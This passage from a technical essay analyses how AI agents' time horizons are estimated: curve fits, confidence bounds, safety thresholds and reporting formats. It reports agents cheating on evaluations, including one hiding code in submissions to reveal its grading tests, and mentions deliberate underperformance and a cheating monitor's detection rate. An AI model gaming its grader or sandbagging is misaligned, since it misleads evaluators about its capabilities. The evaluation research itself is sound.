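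The example above supports them. A plain logistic curve with a slope of 0.5 per doubling stays within two percentage points of the marginal column from 17 minutes to 14 hours, even though the agent's slope on tasks of average difficulty is 1.2. An analyst who didn't know about the three kinds of task would fit something close to the shallower curve. The approximation is worse outside that range. At two minutes, for example, marginal success is 99% and the plain curve gives 95%.

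Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but doubted that they were marginal either, because METR's calculation doesn't explicitly average over difficulties. It doesn't need to, because marginal success at a given length is the share of runs that succeed on tasks of that length, and METR fits its curve to those runs. The real weakness of METR's 80% horizon is that the logistic curve may have the wrong shape.

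Barry had already built a Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition. Its estimates of recent agents' 80% horizons were about twice METR's, mostly within the range of uncertainty, while Moss's were about a tenth of METR's. So two careful models of much the same data gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of ten.

The disagreement has less effect on forecasts. If ability follows a straight line over time, Moss expects the 80% horizon to reach one month in February 2029 by the typical definition and in October 2030 by the marginal one. With an accelerating trend, the gap is 11 months. The choice of trend matters as much, because straight, accelerating and levelling-off curves all fitted the past about equally well. For a 50% horizon of one month, the 95% interval was March 2028 to May 2029 with the straight line and March 2027 to October 2028 with the accelerating curve.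 Recent growth has been faster than the straight line. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months would reach a working month of 167 hours in mid-2027, although those figures come partly from a different suite.

### Tasks whose lengths are only estimates

Barry suspected that estimated task lengths explained much of the disagreement. Moss used a single measure of spread for all tasks, including those that no person had completed. If an expert estimates that a two-hour task takes six hours, the task looks unusually easy for its length, and the model counts the expert's mistake as variation in difficulty. Barry treated timed and untimed tasks separately, and defined the horizon by success on tasks that people had timed. Moss agreed that this could explain why Barry's 80% horizons were longer.

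Barry later measured the errors in the March note for METR, which allows a rough check. On the natural-log scale, Moss's factor of 4.7 corresponds to a variance of 2.4. The error variance is 1.1 for an expert's estimate and 0.2 for the average of three people's times. With 29% of the lengths estimated and the rest timed by three people each, errors would account for about a fifth of the variance. Removing them would reduce the factor to about 4. The errors matter more for the strongest agents, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated lengths.

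So estimated lengths probably explain only part of the gap in Moss's results. By the probit formula, even the full 4.7-fold spread could make the marginal 80% horizon at most 3.7 times shorter than the typical one, but the gaps in the table are more than twentyfold. Kwa could not explain the low marginal values either. Differences in discrimination may contribute, since Moss's model allows tasks on which success depends only weakly on ability, and such tasks keep the average below 80% even when they are short. Whatever the reason, the tenfold claim is weak evidence against METR's 80% horizons. Moss thought that better modelling of the human times would bring the typical and marginal values closer together, and that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on prior assumptions.

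Barry's definition also isn't right for every purpose. A manager deciding whether to give an agent a task can usually only guess how long it would take a person. The agent's success rate falls more gradually with guessed times than with measured ones. The choice of definition will matter more for the suite of Kinniment and colleagues, in which most of the human times are estimates.

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, some tasks would still be unusually hard for agents. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for the reasons by placing GPT-5.4 inside METR's longer tasks and having it grade each one on about 25 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the task resembles common training material and whether an agent can easily check its exact score. It then compared these properties with how far agents' success departed from the fitted curve. With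 so many properties, about one would pass a 5% significance test by chance. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human time probably can't explain difficulty alone and proposes tracking several task properties. Its leading candidate is the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to complete a task, which may be easier to measure for long projects.

### Nguyen and Fithian's two models

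In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian took up the same problem with 228 tasks and 26 agents. They started from the fit in which all agents share one slope and replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible function *f*:

log-odds of success = α − β*f*(log₂ *t*)

Each agent has its own α, which measures its ability, while β and *f* are the same for all. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, here joined at four points, and it can level off but never fall. At the shortest and longest tasks, *f* equals log₂ *t*. If *f* equaled log₂ *t* everywhere, the model would be the shared-slope logistic curve again. METR fitted a separate spline to each agent, so any bend had to be located from that agent's results alone, whereas this model uses the results of all 26 agents.

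Their second model adds the variation between tasks:

difficulty = *f*(log₂ *t*) + family effect + task effect

Both effects follow normal distributions with spreads that can vary with task length. The family effect corresponds to a litter effect. If agents do worse than expected on one crossword, the model predicts that the other crosswords will be hard too. METR weights families by a fixed rule, but the second model estimates from the data how similar tasks in the same family are.

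In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Differences in task difficulty explain some of this agreement, but an agent can also be better or worse at a particular task than its ability would suggest. To account for this extra variation, called overdispersion, Nguyen and Fithian used a beta-binomial model, the kind Williams had applied to litters. For each pair of agent and task, the model draws a success probability from a beta distribution centred on the predicted value, then treats the runs as independent with that probability.

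One number, ρ, sets the correlation between runs. For an agent with even odds on average, it has the following effect on six runs:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that all six runs agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 66% |

The last row is close to the correlation estimated earlier for the GPT-5 agent. In one of the alternative fits for METR, Barry had set the correlation to 0.1 by hand, without separate task difficulties. A correlation of 0.1 is too small to reproduce such close agreement, so that fit only weakly tested what happens when runs agree. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, ρ covers only the agreement that remains after accounting for task difficulty, so it can be smaller than 0.7.

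The correlation changes the estimates as well as their uncertainty, whereas Finney's heterogeneity factor changes only the uncertainty. The beta-binomial model gives less weight per run to tasks that an agent attempted many times, because those runs largely repeat one another.

Nguyen and Fithian obtained a success curve from the second model by averaging over the difficulties that a new task from a new family might have, which is the marginal definition. The spread of difficulty flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon, but for given values of α, β and *f* it does not change the 50% horizon, which is the length *h* at which β*f*(log₂ *h*) equals α.

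### The flat stretch and the agents it moves

The estimated *f* is flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. The flat stretch covers only about 4 of the suite's roughly 16 doublings in task length, so it is consistent with the strong overall relationship that Liu and colleagues found.

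If difficulty rises with task length only a fifth as fast in this region as elsewhere, an error that would otherwise change a horizon by a factor of 1.4 changes it by a factor of 5.7. Horizon estimates here are therefore very sensitive to error, whichever curve the analyst uses.

The six agents most affected, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes on METR's chart, mostly date from the GPT-4 period. The new curves differ from the shared-slope line mainly in the tail for the weakest agents and nearly coincide with it for the strongest, so the new statistical models do little to settle how long the leading agents' horizons are.

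Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each agent's ability α without converting it to time. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's chart, the abilities almost matched METR's values, with an *R*² of 0.996. METR's published horizons were closer to these abilities than to the new model's horizons. An agent's estimated ability depends on its results across the whole suite, so a bend in one region of the relationship between task length and difficulty affects it little, but the conversion from ability to hours depends on that region alone. If the relationship really does bend, METR's chart is a better record of ability than of horizons in hours.

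Lewis (2026) makes a related criticism in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, describing the horizon as roughly an exponential function of the total score on METR's suite. Equal steps in such a score need not be equal gains in capability, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. Plotting ability instead of hours doesn't remove this objection, because the ability scale also depends on the choice of statistical model.

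### What better predictions prove

Nguyen and Fithian calculated the 12 measures described earlier by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Both new models scored better than the shared-slope line on all 12. Because the measures all use the same runs and predictions, this is much weaker evidence than 12 independent successes would be. For most individual agents, the difference in score was too uncertain to tell which curve was better, so the evidence comes from pooling all 26 agents.

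The scores for the 50% and 80% horizons give direct evidence that the new horizons divide the tasks better than the old ones. To reduce noise, the scores average over nearby success rates, from 45% to 55% and from 75% to 85%. Plots across all success rates show a nearly consistent advantage above 40% but don't establish one below it, so they give little support to the new curves as a guide to long tasks that an agent completes only occasionally.

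The test is also limited because the held-out families come from the same suite and use the same set of human times. If experts overestimated how long the long tasks take, a curve fitted to those estimates would still predict held-out results well. Correcting the estimates could even worsen the score while bringing the horizon closer to the truth. Better prediction is therefore good evidence that the horizon is more accurate for tasks like METR's, as measured by METR's labels, but it is not evidence that the labels are right or that the horizon applies to other work.

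Nguyen and Fithian offer better point estimates of the horizons, but their confidence intervals are for differences in score between models. A curve can predict better on average and still have intervals that are too narrow. To test coverage, an evaluator would have to simulate task suites for agents with known horizons, including realistic task families and errors in the human times, and count how often the intervals contain the true horizons.

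Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% limits, which don't account for errors in the curve's shape. Resampling whole task families and refitting the shared spline each time would account for uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the curve's shape, but it would still treat the human times as exact. Moss warned that the Bayesian model's intervals were too narrow because that model also treated the human times as exact.

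## Reporting horizons for safety decisions

The "tail" of a time horizon can mean a point far along the success curve, such as the 95% or the 10% horizon, or the edge of a confidence interval, and readers easily confuse the two. The agent in the worked example has a median horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, and the lower end of its 95% interval is one hour. This means the true median could be as short as one hour, in which case the agent would fail half of all one-hour tasks. The lower end is not a cautious estimate of what the agent can do reliably, since its 80% horizon is only 24 minutes. Testing the agent on more tasks would bring the end of the interval closer to the median, but the 80% horizon would stay far below because that gap depends on the agent's performance, not on the amount of data.

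A safety decision therefore requires choosing both a success rate and either the upper or lower confidence bound. The table gives one-sided 95% bounds for the worked example, calculated using Fieller's formula with 1.645 in place of 1.96 so that the whole 5% risk of error is on one side.

| Success rate | Lower bound | Horizon | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 58 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 10 minutes |
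| 80% | 10 minutes | 24 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 50% | 1 h 7 min | 1 h 50 min | 3 h 5 min |
| 10% | 10 hours | 20 hours | 75 hours |
| 1% | 76 hours | 280 hours | 3,200 hours |

Readers need a number from the top left of the table if they want to rely on the agent, and one from the bottom right if they want to rule out a dangerous ability.

### Relying on an agent

The success rate a user needs depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the user can't tell good work from bad, a success is worth *v*, and a failure does damage *c*. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, handing over the task pays on average when *pv* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or

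*p* > *c* / (*v* + *c*)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, a 50% success rate is enough. If it does four times as much harm, the agent needs an 80% success rate. The 98% in METR's January note, which applies to critical work that is hard to check, corresponds to a failure that does 49 times as much harm as a success does good. A much lower success rate is enough when the user can check the work. If checking takes 12 minutes and a success saves two hours, the agent is worth trying at any success rate above 10%.

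If a manager needs an 80% success rate and can't check the work, the cautious limit on task length for the agent in the example is 10 minutes, not 24. At 24 minutes, there is roughly an even chance that the agent's true success rate is below 80%.

The manager can learn more by trying the agent on the actual job. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks of some length, and the correlation between runs on the same task is 0.7. One success on a task then raises the chance of success on the next run of that task to 94%, and three successes in a row raise it to 97.5%. These figures use the beta-binomial model of repeated runs that Nguyen and Fithian fitted, and they apply only if the job stays the same.

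Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the suite. In its November 2025 evaluation of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR observed that agents could solve hard hour-long coding tasks yet make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treats its benchmark results as rough upper limits on what agents can do in practice, which makes the results a cautious basis for ruling out an ability but not for relying on one. Toxicologists handle a similar gap by dividing the lower bound on a benchmark dose by safety factors. The manager could at least divide by 2.3, since ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by that factor. This would reduce the limit from 10 minutes to four and a half.

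### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Suppose a dangerous task takes an expert 40 hours. The fitted line gives the example agent a 6% chance of success, with an upper bound of 14%, even though the upper bound on the agent's median is only about three hours. That chance may be enough for someone who can try again and recognise a success.

The benefit of the retries depends on how strongly runs on the same task agree. The table gives the chance of at least one success, again from the beta-binomial model.

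| Success rate per run | Attempts | Independent runs | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 36% | 19% |
| 10% | 100 | over 99.9% | 61% | 26% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 9% | 3% |

When attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.7, a failure is strong evidence that the task is beyond the agent, and it lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds from 10% to 3%. The example agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of 1 hour 50 minutes in one attempt. With ten attempts, it would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once on a task of 33 hours if the attempts were independent, but only on a task of 4.4 hours if their correlation were 0.7.

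Relying on the higher correlation would be risky because testers have mostly measured it near the median, where the evidence is best, and from runs with identical instructions. A person trying to misuse an agent can reword the request, split the task, correct the agent halfway through or switch to another agent. METR calculated a horizon of about 10 hours for a "composite" agent that matched the best tested agent on each task, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max agent. METR warns that the composite figure is too high, because it is based on the luckiest agent's result on each task and may include cheating. Still, it suggests that switching agents can help much more than repeating the same run. An evaluator who wants a cautious answer should assume that attempts are independent, unless each failure would raise an alarm and prevent further attempts.

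The choice of software around the AI model also depends on the decision. A user who relies on an agent needs results from the software they will use, while ruling out an ability requires testing the AI model with the best software available. METR found that the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max agent had a horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software, well below the result with METR's software. An agent that deliberately underperformed would also make the upper bound too low. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts of the AI model's reasoning and found none, but considered this weak evidence.

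### The 20-hour level in METR's reports

METR's conclusion about GPT-5 covered further development no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. A limit defined by capability is somewhat circular, so the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered the next six months instead. It considered the dangers of AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and of AI that can acquire resources and keep itself running without human help.

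To set an upper limit, METR resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a horizon for the new agent and a growth rate for OpenAI's agents. METR projected each horizon forward at the matching rate, starting 60 days before the measurement in case OpenAI had been using similar AI models internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, a level it considered too low for either danger.

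The 20-hour level applies to the upper confidence limit on a projected *median*. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons imply that its log-odds of success fall by 0.57 with each doubling of task length. With that slope, an agent whose median was 13 hours 25 minutes would succeed on 42% of 20-hour tasks, and its 10% horizon would be about 194 hours, or more than a month of work.

METR's choice makes sense for the two dangers it considered, because both require an agent that rarely fails. Reviewing and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write, so a tenfold speed-up would require engineers to check very little of the code. The 80% horizon is closer to what matters for that danger, and a limit on the median is stricter than the same limit on the 80% horizon. But the limit would not be strict enough for a danger that needs only one success in ten attempts.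 METR did not assess misuse in that report.

METR's projected limit, which covered only OpenAI, left little margin. In February 2026, the agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval extending to 66 hours. Forecasts by individuals were also too low. In January, Cotra expected a leading horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By November, the leading agents had reached about a working week.

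Scoring decisions can change the upper limit as much as the statistics do. METR's automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max agent as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the median from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes and the upper limit from 10 hours to 6. METR also found seven tasks on which the agent seemed to have failed through no fault of its own. Excluding those tasks and counting cheating as success gave a median of 5 hours 15 minutes and an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR considered this result still far from concerning, but the six-month projection had multiplied the original upper limit by about 2.3. The same factor would raise 17.4 hours to 40, twice the level of concern. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on scoring, although this example is extreme because there is a good case against counting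 cheating as success.

METR also gave the agent two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours, and it failed all five attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, five failures on a project would still be compatible with a success rate as high as 45% on that project. The evidence about 20-hour tasks in general is weaker. If an agent either can or can't do a given task, failing two tasks is compatible with being able to do up to 78% of all such tasks.

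By June 2026 METR could no longer set an upper limit this way. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than with any other public AI model it had tested on its standard software, and the horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. In one task the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to mark it. That month, in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest tasks and found them too easy to put an upper limit on the agent's ability. It still judged the agent unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgement partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic, and did not express it as a horizon.

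### A threshold on the pace of progress

Anthropic's safety framework uses a different measure, the rate at which AI capabilities improve. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the improvement, if automation is a plausible cause.

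The amount by which AI speeds up research is a more direct measure of the danger than a time horizon is. METR explained in a January note that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI automates, because the remaining failures may be harder to fix. To convert a horizon into a research speed-up, an analyst would also need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its output and writing code themselves.

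But the pace of progress is also hard to measure. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report on this risk for relying on a staff survey that was too small and had insufficiently detailed questions. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that progress had accelerated, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and stated that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July AI models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

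The disagreement is partly about which side of an interval to use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's later estimate as roughly 2, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. If the uncertainty stays proportionally the same, a rule with a threshold of 2 would take effect when the central estimate reached about 1.3 if it used the upper limit, 2 if it used the central estimate, and about 3 if it used the lower limit. Anthropic's wording, as Cotra reports it, does not specify which to use. An early warning should use the upper limit because it is meant to come before anyone is sure.

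Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. Cotra reports that METR's figure comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this index has no external unit such as human time. If one point means a larger gain at the top of the scale than at the bottom, gaining twice as many points per year does not mean that progress is twice as fast. Other evidence might settle this, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

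### The case for the median, and what a 99% horizon would take

METR reports the median most prominently, even though people need one end of the curve to decide whether to rely on an agent and the other to rule out an ability. The median is the most precise horizon and depends least on the choice of curve. In METR's January note, Kwa also argues that the growth rate matters more than any agent's exact horizon. Kwa describes the published 80% horizon as something of an afterthought that served as a check on the main result.

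Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths. The rule of three gives this number for showing a failure rate below 1% when the agent fails none of them. If each band covered a factor of four, six bands would run from one minute to 68 hours and need 1,800 tasks, compared with 228 in METR's largest suite with published data.

Even 300 tasks per band would often be too few. An agent that truly succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing 300 unrelated tasks without a failure. An evaluator would need about 1,900 tasks in the band, with up to 12 failures allowed, to have an 80% chance of showing that this agent succeeds at least 99% of the time.

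The tasks must also be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken or unfair, a perfect agent scores 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every agent is zero. Kwa therefore asks for a rate of faulty scoring far below 1%. METR found seven suspect tasks in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, or 4% of the 170 in the suite, by reviewing only some of the failed runs.

Undetected cheating causes the opposite problem at the other end of the curve by making an agent seem able to do tasks it can't. METR's monitor caught about 95% of known cheating in a separate test. At that rate, it would have missed about one cheating run among the 385, or 0.2%. That hardly affects a 10% horizon but could noticeably lengthen a 1% horizon, especially for an agent that cheats more often.

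### Horizons defined by human reliability

People also fail long tasks, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard for deciding whether an agent can replace them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as METR's human participants. This is the length at which the two fitted curves cross. Writing A for the agent and H for the humans, and setting their log-odds equal, gives

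log₂ *t* = (β_A log₂ *h*_A − β_H log₂ *h*_H) / (β_A − β_H)

The crossing for the agent built on GPT-5 was at 4.5 hours, about twice its median horizon. The crossing time doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the median horizon over the same period.

The denominator is the difference between the agent's slope and the human slope. Agents' curves have been steeper than the human one, but as the slopes approach each other, the crossing moves toward infinity. The essay describes this as an advantage because an agent can then surpass people at every length, but it also makes the estimate very unstable. The human figures (50% success at 1.5 hours and 22% at 16 hours) imply a slope of 0.37, and GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of 0.58. With these rounded values, the curves cross at 4.8 hours. If the agent's slope were 20% shallower, a change of about one standard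 error in the worked example, they would cross at 12.5 hours. If it were 36% shallower, they would never cross. Fieller's theorem applies here as it does to the median, and it gives an unbounded confidence set whenever the two slopes are not clearly different.

The human-relative horizon can also get longer when an agent fails more of the short tasks. This happens when the slope becomes shallower while the median stays fixed.

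Any forecast based on the crossing also depends on the measured human success rates, which METR considers artificially low because participants had reasons to give up early. The essay predicted that AI would exceed human reliability at every task length by September 2026. Assuming that people succeed on half of 16-hour tasks moved the date to December 2026, and assuming 80% moved it to April 2027. Extrapolating the agents' slopes alone gave about 2029. According to an addendum, the agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had already roughly matched the human slope in late 2025, when its median horizon was under five hours. Few people would conclude from this that the agent could replace a programmer on projects of every length.

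Comparing success rates at a fixed task length avoids the unstable division. On eight-hour tasks, the fitted curves give success rates of 26% for the GPT-5 agent and 29% for people. Making the agent's slope 20% shallower raises its success rate only to 30% but moves the crossing by a factor of 2.6.

### A reporting format

An evaluator can serve both kinds of decision by publishing the whole success curve with a confidence band, the success rates at a few task lengths chosen in advance, and one-sided bounds on the horizons. The report should also mark every number that lies beyond the tested lengths. For the worked example, the fixed-length part would look like this:

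| Task length | Tasks passed | Fitted success | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 seconds (extrapolated) | none tested | 99% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 3.75 minutes | 19 of 20 | 96% | 89% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 17 of 20 | 86% | 76% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 13 of 20 | 63% | 52% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 7 of 20 | 33% | 23% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 2 of 20 | 12% | 6% | 23% |
| 64 hours (extrapolated) | none tested | 4% | 1% | 11% |

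A manager who needs an 80% success rate cannot be sure of getting it on 15-minute tasks, although the fitted rate is 86%. For someone worried about a 64-hour task, the fitted rate of 4% is reassuring, but no direct evidence supports it. The bounds in the two marked rows look narrow, but they are the least trustworthy in the table because they assume that the fitted line stays straight.

Each of these bounds holds for a task length that the reader picks before seeing the results. A reader who searches the curve for the most worrying point needs a wider band that covers the whole curve at once. For a two-parameter curve, the multiplier in the two-sided band increases from 1.96 to 2.45. This raises the upper edge at 16 hours from 26% to 31%.

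The success rate on tasks of a fixed length is easy to understand without a fitted curve, and an analyst can convert changes in it into a trend in the horizon. Suppose agents' success rate on three-hour tasks rises from 25% to 50% in six months. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, the agents' horizon has doubled about every 3.3 months. An overall rate of 50% could be 80% on one kind of work and 20% on another, so an evaluator should also publish the rate for each kind.

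Nguyen and Fithian plot the same kind of information over time, with one line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where two lines are close together, as they are for 4 and 15 minutes, the difference in length is a weak predictor of an agent's chance of success. They concede that the exponential trend is harder to see in this plot than in a chart of medians. Each line also becomes uninformative once agents nearly always succeed at that length, so the median remains the better summary of progress over many years.

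METR published enough data on the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max agent to fill in part of this format. The lower limit on the agent's 80% horizon was 9 minutes, and its median horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. The fitted line puts its 10% horizon at about 39 hours, which should be marked as an extrapolation because the longest task in the suite took 30 hours. An evaluator should also report results both with confirmed cheating counted as failure and with it counted as success, since that choice changed this agent's upper limit by four hours.

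The agent that passed 95 of 100 tasks is harder to report on. It passed 17 of 20 tasks that were 16 hours long, so the report could state with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds on at least 66% of tasks of that length. The report would have to list the upper bound on the agent's median-success task length as "none", which is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a claim that the agent is harmless.

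To replace an extrapolated value with evidence, the evaluator has to build longer tasks. Showing that an agent succeeds on less than 10% of 64-hour tasks requires 29 unrelated tasks, and the agent must fail all of them. Under the earlier assumptions, with four people timing each task, this would take about 7,700 hours of skilled work, three times as much as the whole suite in the example. If the first agent's true success rate at 64 hours is 4%, as the fitted line estimates, the agent has only about a one-in-three chance of failing all 29.
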